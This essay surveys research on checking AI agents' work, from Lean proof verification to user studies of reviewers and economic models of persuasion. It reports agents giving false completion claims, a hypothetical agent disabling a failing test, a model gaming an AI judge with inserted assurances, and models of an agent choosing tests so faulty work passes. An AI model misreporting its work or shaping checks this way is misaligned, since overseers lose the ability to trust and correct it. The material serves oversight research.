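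The map sends a third point there as well. The remaining check, that the determinant is −2 everywhere, takes longer by hand but is routine. The mathematician Terence Tao calls the verification extremely quick in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). Finding the map was harder, because more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant had to cancel, and Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the map with Isabelle, a proof-checking program, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement.

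A blog post from the same week, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), shows how little the certificate depends on anyone's testimony. Its author asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that the question was mistaken because nobody had found a counterexample, presumably repeating what had been true when its training data ended. A reader could have corrected this error by checking the counterexample by hand.

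### What a proof checker leaves to people

Four months later Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, followed within hours by OpenAI. The result concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have more terms, but the permanent still differs only in having no minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but the proof shows that no procedure built from additions and multiplications can do the same for permanents, because the number of steps eventually outgrows every polynomial in the size of the table (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026).

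That claim covers every possible procedure, including ones nobody has thought of, so no single example can settle it the way three points settled the Jacobian conjecture, and someone has to check an argument. Both companies therefore supplied versions for Lean, a proof checker. In Lean, an author writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The kernel applies the same rules however careful the author is, and whether the author is a person or a language model. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that this certifies the proofs well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally demand.

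*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese report by 新智元 on the two releases, puts Anthropic's paper at 70 pages with 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's Lean version at about 440,000 lines. It also explains that Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. The two could differ if an author left out an assumption or changed a definition.

Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account fall below zero. The formal specification records balances as natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0, and Lean defines subtraction on them so that 3 − 5 is 0. The theorem "no balance is ever below zero" is then true of any software, including software that lets customers withdraw €5 from an account with €3 in it. The proof is valid, but it has a likelihood ratio of 1 for what the bank wanted to know, which means it provides no evidence either way.

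People did a good deal of work to rule out such mistakes in another AI-written proof that Alpöge released, on 20 November 2026. It proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
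- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

The code was far too long to read, but the statement was short enough to read and came from the library, not from the party trying to prove it. An overseer who writes the acceptance test before the agent starts work has the same advantage.

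Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an author could cheat by adding the desired theorem as an axiom. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found only Lean's three standard axioms behind the main results. He also found that the library files matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out an altered definition there. He ran the checks with Claude Code, so a reader of his results table is relying on a secondhand report of an agent's work. But anyone can repeat the checks, and one of the independent checkers verified the whole proof in 28 minutes.

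The checkers can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in reported bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs during 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a difficult proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. The usual defence is to run several checkers and hope they do not share a bug. Breitner has written a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof of its correctness.

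A valid Lean proof may still differ from the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. They conclude that checking an AI system's translation may offer no confidence in the original text. They are right about the text, but if the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant, the theorem is true even if the English version is muddled. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which presents a method for translating Euclid's proofs into Lean faithfully, distinguishes faithfulness to a statement from faithfulness to the reasoning behind it. Someone who only wants to know whether the result holds needs just the first, while a mathematician who wants to reuse the reasoning needs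 both.

Formal proofs are quick to check but can be slow to write. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a well-known proof in which one step is that a computer can do some simple operations on bits quickly. The written proof left this out because it is so obvious, but formalising it is very complicated. AI systems are reducing this work. Before the post appeared, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of one of the results that prompted it.

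### Evidence beside each claim

Most work people give to agents has no formal statement to prove. For example, nobody can write down in Lean what it means for a settings page to suit a customer. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in more than a third of the coding reports they sampled. They propose a more modest standard than proof, under which an agent that claims work is complete, or that something functions, should state which version the claim concerns, the conditions under which it checked the claim, the record that supports it, and what remains unverified.

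An agent had tested a plug-in only with a mock client. The rewritten report gives the 19-millisecond start-up time with that client and adds that start-up in the real program still needs checking. This credits the agent's achievement and lets the user know what to try next.

Naming the version would have exposed another error. An agent uploaded a repair and told the user that it was "already on that PR", but the project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the repair, so the merged code could not contain it. Comparing the two times would have been enough to refute the claim.

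Other errors would survive even if agents attached evidence to their reports. In one database task, every new, rebuilt or recovered table had to have the same indexes. Two tests of this requirement passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete." But the code stopped early if a table already had a certain kind of key, so it never restored that table's missing indexes. The test output would have been just as convincing attached to the agent's report as it was in the transcript. An honest list of unverified conditions would have helped only if the agent had thought of this one.

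The kinds of error in Yang and colleagues' 339 challenged claims give a rough idea of how much the proposal could achieve. The last column below is a judgement based on their descriptions, since nobody has measured it.

| Kind of error | Share of claims | Would evidence beside the claim expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a partial step or limited test as proof that something works | 17% | Usually, if the report says what the agent tested |
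| Misreporting a count or the result of a check | 9% | Usually, if the output is complete |
| Crediting work to the wrong version or object | 7% | Usually, if the report identifies both |
| Claiming completeness when a part is missing | 32% | Only if the report goes through every required part |
| Promising behaviour under a condition the code does not handle | 21% | Seldom |
| Giving an unsupported or false technical explanation | 12% | Sometimes, if the explanation has a test of its own |

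The format would therefore handle about a third of these claims fairly easily. The largest group needs a list of requirements as well as evidence, and the list should preferably come from the overseer, for the same reason that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib.

Even in the easier cases, whether the evidence helps depends on the reader. Yang and colleagues think that showing the code checker's line "No fixes applied" next to "All clean" would have revealed that the line recorded only that the run had finished, not that the code was clean. A reader who knew the tool might have noticed this, but most people would probably have taken the line as confirmation that the code was clean.

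An agent can also select or edit the output it attaches. A safer report cites a numbered command in the transcript, and other software fetches the output, so the overseer knows that the command produced it.

The same format can help when one agent takes over from another. Yang and colleagues recommend that progress notes list established results with their evidence and list pending checks separately. If the to-do list for the unwritten feature had used this format, the agent that ticked its last item would have seen that the earlier ticks had no evidence beside them.

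### Rewarding an honest account

An agent may leave the "unverified" part of a report empty because it overlooked a gap, or because it learned in training that admitting gaps is penalized. OpenAI's December 2025 research on "confessions" addressed the second problem by rewarding honesty in a report separate from the work.

A hypothetical example shows why grading honesty separately from the task could help. Suppose an agent has disabled a failing test. If it says nothing, it has a 70% chance of earning one point for the task, so silence earns 0.7 points on average. If it admits the trick, it earns nothing. Now suppose that the admission cannot affect the task score, and that a second grader gives one point for an account in which it finds no concealment. If this grader misses half of all concealments, silence earns 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 points on average and honesty earns 0.7 + 1 = 1.7. Even a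 mediocre honesty grader can therefore make honesty the higher-scoring choice, as long as admitting the trick doesn't lower the agent's score for the task.

But the scheme rewards the agent only for reporting what it knows, so it would not have prevented the shopping agent's sincere mistake about the forged confirmation.

Yang and colleagues also want evaluators to score the report separately from the task. To test the scoring, they suggest writing three reports on the same finished work, one overstated, one accurate and one so hedged that it claims almost nothing. All three should get the same task score, but the accurate one should get the highest report score. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, in seven places, but one of them, a chart button, had received only supporting code. A good correction keeps the places where the tooltip works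 and flags the button. Withdrawing the whole list would remove the false claim but hide real progress.

An agent can learn to exploit an imperfect grader. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. A model trained to confess might similarly learn to admit small faults in a style that the grader scores highly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet tested whether feedback on individual claims makes reports more accurate without slowing the work.

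### Which tasks allow a cheap check

Claims that something exists are usually the easiest to check. An agent that says it has found a bug can supply the input that crashes the program. An agent that has drawn up a nursing rota can hand it over, and a short script can confirm that every shift has a nurse and nobody works two shifts at once. Many changes to records are just as easy to check, since the overseer can look up the reservation or the refund.

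Claims that something does not exist are much harder to prove. No single example can establish that "this program has no security holes" or "nobody has published this result before", the way a crashing input establishes that a program has a bug. A long and careful search makes such claims more likely to be true, but the evidence for the search is mostly the agent's own record of where it looked. The exceptions are claims with few enough possibilities to check one by one, such as 80 files that an agent says it has read, and claims that someone has formally proved.

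Claims about the best option fall in between. A delivery route of 412 kilometres proves that the round can be done in that distance, which an overseer can check with a map, but it does not prove that no shorter route exists. For some problems, such as finding the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets fixed nutritional limits, mathematicians know how to produce a second set of numbers that proves no cheaper mix is possible. Most problems have no such convenient proof, and an overseer may have to accept an improvement, such as a route shorter than last year's, without knowing whether it is the best option.

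Some work has no agreed statement to check. A letter to a bereaved customer may contain the right name and refund, which are easy to confirm, and still be tactless. Legal advice, product design and research plans often mix parts that are easy to confirm with parts that are not. The overseer can ask the agent to separate the parts that have certificates, then use the time saved to read the rest.

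## What demonstrations cost and how well people read them

A reviewer often has to read an agent's work more than once. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. Some felt they had to review all the code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed other parts. One spent a long time working out the agent's code to change something as small as a font size. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 56% of developers reported effects on their fatigue, and one had lost the patience to read line by line.

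Running the work also uses computing power. In the tests described in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a second model has to open a web page, click on it and look again, because a screenshot taken before the click does not show its effect. Each extra look gives the model another image to process, which costs money. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom worried about this expense, but most worked for firms with generous computing allowances.

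Demonstrations also cause delay. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which pull requests with tests took longer to complete. Those pull requests also tended to be larger, so the tests may not have caused all of the delay. But if a security fix has to wait a day for a full test run, attackers have another day to exploit the vulnerability.

Some of the interviewed developers worried about customer data reaching the outside companies that run the models, and a demonstration can add to this exposure. Suppose an agent fixes a billing page and takes a screenshot of a real account to show that the balance is right. The customer's name and balance may then reach a reviewer, a log and a second company whose model checks the image.

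Demonstration is most awkward when an agent can demonstrate an action only by performing it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 12 people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The log listed all three items and the participant believed it, but the shopping cart contained only two. Checking the cart would have exposed the error before anyone paid. But even a correct cart does not show that the shop will accept the card, which can be confirmed only by paying. Magentic-UI asks for the user's approval before any irreversible step, which prevents unwanted purchases but shows only what the agent is about to do.

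An overseer has to weigh the resources that demonstrations take against the harm from accepting bad work, including the extra messages and agent time that result from a wrong report.

### Test copies and dry runs

Overseers can avoid most side effects by having the agent act on a copy of the system or asking for a dry run, in which a program lists what it would do without doing it. They can also reuse saved evidence. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), a paper on turning ordinary software into practice environments for agents, one agent saves screenshots and database checks, and a second agent reviews them later without starting the software again.

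| Substitute | Example | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | The agent deletes old accounts from a copy of the database | Whether the live database has the same permissions and the same odd records |
| Dry run | The program lists 212 accounts that it would delete | Whether the deletion works, and whether the list will be the same tomorrow |
| Test payment | A made-up card number buys a ticket in the payment company's test mode | Whether a real bank will approve a real charge |
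| Message to the overseer | The agent sends a refund notice to the overseer's own address | Whether the real notice will go to the right customer |
| Saved evidence | A second agent studies last week's screenshots | Anything that has changed since, or that nobody recorded |

A dry run of a program that deletes accounts usually selects the accounts with the same code as the real run, but doesn't run the code that deletes them. It can therefore be strong evidence that the program selects the right accounts, but almost no evidence that it can delete them (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

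Protecting privacy makes test copies less realistic. A copy filled with invented customers exposes no real person's data, but the invented customers probably all have surnames and valid addresses, and the program may fail on a real customer who has neither. When the action is reversible, the overseer can test some of what the copy misses with a small real trial, such as backing up and deleting one account or buying one refundable ticket.

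### Claims that are hard or impossible to demonstrate

Suppose an agent reports that it fixed a fault and changed nothing else. If the project is under version control, which records every edit, the overseer can list every changed line in seconds. But that list wouldn't show whether the agent had also changed a setting on a remote server or sent an email. For those, the overseer has to trust the agent's report or search the transcript for commands that could have had such effects.

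A claim that a program works on all inputs is also out of reach for ordinary testing. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has $2^{128}$ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about $10^{22}$ years. Random testing can only limit how common failures are. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, it has a probability of

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

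of passing 300 random tests. Passing them all is therefore good evidence that the program fails on fewer than 1% of inputs like those in the tests, but a fault that appears only on 29 February could easily survive. A formal proof can cover every input, but most programs don't have one.

It is harder still to tell why an agent chose one option over another, because the result may look the same whatever the reason. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, 2026) discusses a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Even a user who reads such a log often cannot tell why an agent picked a tool or relaxed a constraint. An overseer could rerun the task with one condition changed. For example, if the agent says it chose a supplier for the low price, the overseer can raise the price and see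 whether the choice changes. This shows how the agent tends to choose, but not what caused the original choice. Asking the agent is easier but less reliable. One of the developers interviewed estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons a tenth of the time and sounded confident anyway.

### A correct number from the wrong method

Passi and Singh also did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the researchers at first believed the agent had succeeded.

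They discovered the substitution when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Testing the agent on a second batch of flies might also have exposed it, since the agent would have had to get lucky again. Although the original answer was good evidence of those flies' average speed, it did little to show that the agent had measured them all.

The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described a subtler fault in another task, labeling when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. He first plots the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. The plot quickly reveals some serious mistakes, such as tracking the wrong body part. But Python numbers items from 0 and MATLAB from 1, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame, even though the code runs without errors and the plot still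 looks right.

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 53% of researchers described running AI-written code to see whether it gave errors, 23% described inspecting its output and 19% described reading the code. Many researchers would have stopped after running the code, which would have caught neither of the laboratory's faults.

Fieldwork can uncover faults like these, which nobody thought to plant, and show why they matter to the people doing the work. But Passi and Singh chose their cases from one laboratory, so the cases can't show how often such faults occur or how often reviewers miss them.

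### Finding planted faults

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which the researchers knew where the faults were, so they could count the ones people missed. The 36 participants, who all knew Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a fault that caused an automatic check to fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent fault that the check did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

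Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results (39%). After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others.

One silent fault was in a program that added up a customer's charges. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could have exposed this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily have revealed anything, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each fault:

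| Step | Silent-fault tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by another route |

Most participants therefore made some effort, but many of them directed it poorly. In 23 tasks they only did something general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five others they produced output that exposed the fault but misread that output. Skill helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people.

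The 39% rate is specific to these faults. Participants fixed 75% of the billing faults but only 8% of those in the hardest task. One participant also admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant, and people might check more carefully when a mistake could cost them money.

Reviewing a short test instead of a whole program is still not easy. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its result. One function checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together. A faulty assertion for it skips pairs of equal numbers, which are as close as two numbers can be.

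The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions rightly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They therefore approved 51% of the incorrect assertions, and their approval had a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{0.74}{0.51} \approx 1.5.$$

If half of all assertions were correct, a programmer's approval would raise the probability that a particular one was correct from 50% to only 59%. The assertions came from old models, but a newer model's mistakes would probably be harder to spot, because fewer would be obvious.

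### Whether a convincing demonstration lowers vigilance

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, several of whom read test results instead of the code and took a pass as a guarantee. In the Python experiment, one participant also assumed the solution was correct once the tests and the required check had passed. Such accounts explain why people stop checking, which is rarely clear from a log. But people can't describe faults they never noticed, and they may remember themselves as more careful than they were.

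The Python experiment cannot show whether seeing code pass the check made participants less careful, because all the code with silent faults passed. Measuring that effect would require a second group to review the same faulty code without seeing any result. Participants did something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, which counts somewhat against the idea that a pass made them less careful.

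A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, and those 11 tasks came from only six people. Across the whole experiment, participants fixed silent faults about equally often before and after they had seen a visible one.

Surveys suggest that developers are warier of agents than of people. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. For human-written changes, 41% said tests of the risky behaviour most often satisfied them, compared with 24% for AI-written ones. If they could not verify part of a change in time, 19% would block a human-written change and 44% an AI-written one. They were also more likely to run or inspect tests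 on AI-written changes, so they wanted more demonstrations but found them less sufficient. Reviewers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were similarly less willing to accept AI-written changes without an explanation, even when the automatic tests had passed.

These answers describe what people usually do, and an experiment gave a different result. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged code labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label made no statistically supported difference to what they accepted, but more complex code led them to accept more wrong changes. Developers may be suspicious of AI-written code and still miss its faults. Their habits can also change in either direction. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), one developer recalled being much more cautious six months earlier, while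 another was spending more time on checking.

The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Twelve new participants judged a browser agent's answers, half of which were wrong. For half of the answers, they saw only the ordinary record of the agent's steps. For the rest, they also saw a list of requirements with coloured marks, links to the relevant screenshots and a list of the agent's assumptions. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick.

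| | Ordinary record | Record with checklist and links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence in those acceptances, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

(The counts are calculated from the published averages.) The more convincing presentation made people surer of their mistakes without making them miss more errors. With so few participants, a moderate effect on accuracy in either direction could have gone undetected. The extra confidence could still do harm outside the laboratory, where people who feel sure are less likely to ask a colleague.

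Kaufman and Murali found a similar rise in confidence. Comments explaining the assertions did not improve programmers' judgement overall. Poor comments led to worse judgements than good ones, and raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. In 2023, Perry and colleagues reported that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. However, those participants were writing code with an early assistant, not reviewing an agent's finished work.

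### Presentations that helped reviewers

Before designing the checklist, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had compared three simpler summaries of an agent's work, again with 12 people. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with statements linked to screenshots, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the specification. They took nearly nine minutes per answer with the specification and six and a half with the others. Each format was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to errors that were easier to spot.

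People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step properly. The list of assumptions can show where the agent guessed. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. When the agent couldn't find the youth price, it usually made up an estimate, and only half of the participants affected noticed. A line such as "youth price estimated" would have shown the others what to look up. One participant liked the specification because it was the only format that showed what the agent couldn't find.

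Evidence seems to help more when it comes without a verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking AI answers missed more errors when the supporting information also recommended a decision. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a related experiment on 122 difficult questions. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points where the model was right, but made no significant difference where it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this pattern. But where the model was right, they scored 25 points lower than those who saw its two answers.

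Jarmak describes research in which people checked AI output more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious to them. He warns that nearly all such evidence comes from before agents could work alone for long periods. A link from a claim to the right line of a log is probably still useful after an eight-hour run, but nobody can check hundreds of links as carefully as one.

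Feedback on missed faults may help reviewers choose better checks. Halfway through the Python experiment, participants learned how their first three programs had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent faults before this feedback and 51% after it. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks produced evidence that could expose the fault, and participants more often recognised it. Practice with the tasks may account for some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, and remained almost as high for the programs that were still wrong.

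## Mathematical models of when a check is worth its cost

Even a check that misses many faults can pay for itself if faults are common and expensive. Let $q$ be the probability that a piece of reported work is faulty, $d$ the probability that the check finds the fault, and $L$ the loss that finding it prevents. The check costs $c$. With probability $f$ it also raises a false alarm about sound work, which costs $R$ to clear up. On average, checking pays if

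$$q\,d\,L > c + (1-q)\,f\,R.$$

The left side is the loss that the overseer can expect to prevent, and the right side is the expected cost, including false alarms.

Suppose an agent repairs billing software and one repair in five is faulty. A fault that nobody finds in time gives the overseer an extra hour of work. A five-minute test finds 80% of the faults but wrongly flags 5% of the sound repairs, and each false alarm takes ten minutes to clear up. On average, the test prevents 0.2 × 0.8 × 60 = 9.6 minutes of work per repair and takes 5 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.4 minutes, including false alarms, so it saves 4.2 minutes.

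If the agent can influence the test, for instance by choosing the inputs, $d$ might fall to 0.3. The test would then prevent only 3.6 minutes of work, too little to justify running it. With the other figures unchanged, the test has to find at least 45% of the faults to be worth running.

An overseer can also solve for the fault rate at which the original test breaks even:

$$q^* = \frac{c + fR}{dL + fR} = \frac{5.5}{48.5} \approx 11.3\%.$$

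The $q$ to compare with this figure is the probability of a fault after reading the agent's report. In Advani's benchmark runs, for example, about 12% of the retail tasks that the agent reported as done had failed, compared with under 1% in telecom. At these costs, the test would barely be worth running in retail and would waste time in telecom.

The result of one check changes the value of the next. A pass lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to 5%, and a second, independent test of the same kind would then prevent only 2.4 minutes of work, less than half the time the test takes. A failure raises the probability to 80%. Suppose a full review takes 20 minutes and finds 95% of faults. Reviewing every repair would prevent an average of 11.4 minutes of work per review, less than the review takes, but reviewing only repairs that failed the quick test would prevent 45.6 minutes per review.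 *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts with this structure. A customer pays an AI provider that may secretly use a cheaper model, looks first at a rough measure of quality, and decides from the result whether to pay for a better measure.

The formula uses an average loss, which is accurate only if the check finds faults that cause large losses as often as those that cause small ones. Suppose that nine faults in ten lose 10 minutes each and the tenth loses 510, so the average is still 60. A test that finds all the 10-minute faults but misses the others has a detection rate of 0.9. The formula gives it a benefit of 10.8 minutes per repair, but the true benefit is 1.8 minutes.

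Finding an error helps only if someone can correct it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can hand tasks to an AI system, so it multiplies the chance of detecting an error by the chance that the worker can do the task properly. If that second chance is 90%, the 9.6 minutes in the billing example fall to about 8.6.

### When the agent chooses the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much someone can gain by choosing a test, even if they report its result truthfully. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and must report the outcome in full.

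Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30%. The prosecutor does better with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three-sevenths of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
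| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants in the first column are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. In terms of likelihood ratios, the prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7, and the prosecutor has chosen evidence with a ratio of

$$\frac{1}{3/7} = \frac{7}{3},$$

which brings the odds to exactly 1 to 1. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The judge also gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as by acquitting everyone without looking at any evidence.

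An agent that picks its own tests is in the prosecutor's position. Suppose 80 of 100 billing repairs are sound and 20 are faulty, with half of the faults affecting refunds. The overseer accepts a repair without a further check if the probability of a fault is below 11.3%. If the agent tests ordinary charges thoroughly but doesn't test refunds, all 80 sound repairs pass and so do 10 faulty ones. Only 11.1% of the repairs that pass are faulty, so the overseer accepts all 90. That is 10 more than the overseer would have accepted if the tests had exposed every fault, even though the agent forged nothing and the overseer made no arithmetic mistake.

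The stricter the judge's standard, the fewer innocent defendants the prosecutor can make look guilty. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the limit would be three. An overseer can set a stricter standard by making their own check quicker. If the five-minute test took two minutes, it would be worth running whenever more than about 5.2% of repairs were faulty. The agent would then need tests that let through no more than 4 of the 20 faulty repairs, and the overseer would benefit even if they never ran the two-minute test.

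These calculations assume that the overseer knows what the agent's tests leave out. An overseer who wrongly believes the tests cover refunds is worse off than the judge, who knows exactly how the prosecutor investigated. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor knows no more than the judge when choosing the investigation and can't conceal the outcome. But an agent may already know where its program fails, and may run many tests before showing any.

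An agent's ability to conceal results need not help the overseer, even if the overseer suspects concealment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender investigates privately and then chooses which genuine results to disclose. The sender can still do as well as the prosecutor if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has some response that the sender likes no better than the outcomes it is aiming for. Rejecting work without convincing evidence is one such response. This policy gives the agent a reason to produce evidence, but the agent still chooses how revealing that evidence is.

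*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies the theory to an AI system that advises a person about several facts at once. The person wants to judge each fact correctly, while the AI's objective is to get as many "yes" judgements as possible. If the facts are independent and the AI uses its best strategy, the person makes no more correct judgements on average than they would without advice. For example, judging ten program components that each have a 30% chance of working is the prosecutor's example repeated ten times. An overseer would judge seven correctly on average, whether they assumed all ten were broken or followed the agent's reports.

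If the facts are related, the person's score may rise, but never by more than half. In one example with six related facts, it rose by about 26%.

### Words, evidence and silence

If the prosecutor could report any outcome, he would always report evidence of guilt, and the judge would ignore him. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) points out that he therefore benefits from being bound to tell the truth. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it, as when an agent reports "done" without evidence.

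How much cheap talk can convey depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it can reveal everything when their interests agree completely, but nothing useful when they are exactly opposed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the cases in between and finds that the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

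Suppose an agent has finished some share of a task, with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely, and wants the overseer to believe that it has finished 10 percentage points more than it has. If the overseer believed exact figures, the agent would add 10 points to each, so the overseer can't rely on them. The agent can still report credibly if it says only whether the share is below or above 30%, which leads the overseer to estimate 15% or 65%. An agent that has finished exactly 30% would like the overseer to believe 40%, which is equally far from both estimates. An agent that has finished less prefers the lower estimate, and one that has finished more prefers the higher, so neither has a reason to lie. With this 10-point bias, honest reports can't divide the scale into more than two ranges, and with a bias of 25 points or more, the agent can't credibly convey anything.

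*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but can't lie, as two ends of a continuum. A test log that the overseer's own system recorded is close to verifiable disclosure. Output that the agent pasted into its report falls between the two ends, because the agent could have altered it but might get caught.

With verifiable evidence, silence can be informative. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that sellers who can prove their quality for free will end up doing so, a result that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls the "unraveling" argument. Suppose five agents have written programs that pass 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of a standard test, and each can show its score or say nothing:

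1. If nobody shows a score, the overseer assumes the average, 60%. The agents with 100% and 80% gain by showing theirs.
2. The average of the silent agents is now 40%, so the agent with 60% shows its score too.
3. The average falls to 30%, and the agent with 40% also gains by showing its score.
4. Only the agent with 20% has nothing to gain, so the overseer can infer its score from its silence.

The overseer learns every score without having to demand one. But the argument assumes that agents lose nothing by showing their scores. If showing a score were as bad for an agent as a 15-point drop in the overseer's estimate, the process would stop after the second step, because the agent with 40% would gain only 10 points. The overseer then couldn't tell whether a silent agent had scored 40% or 20%.

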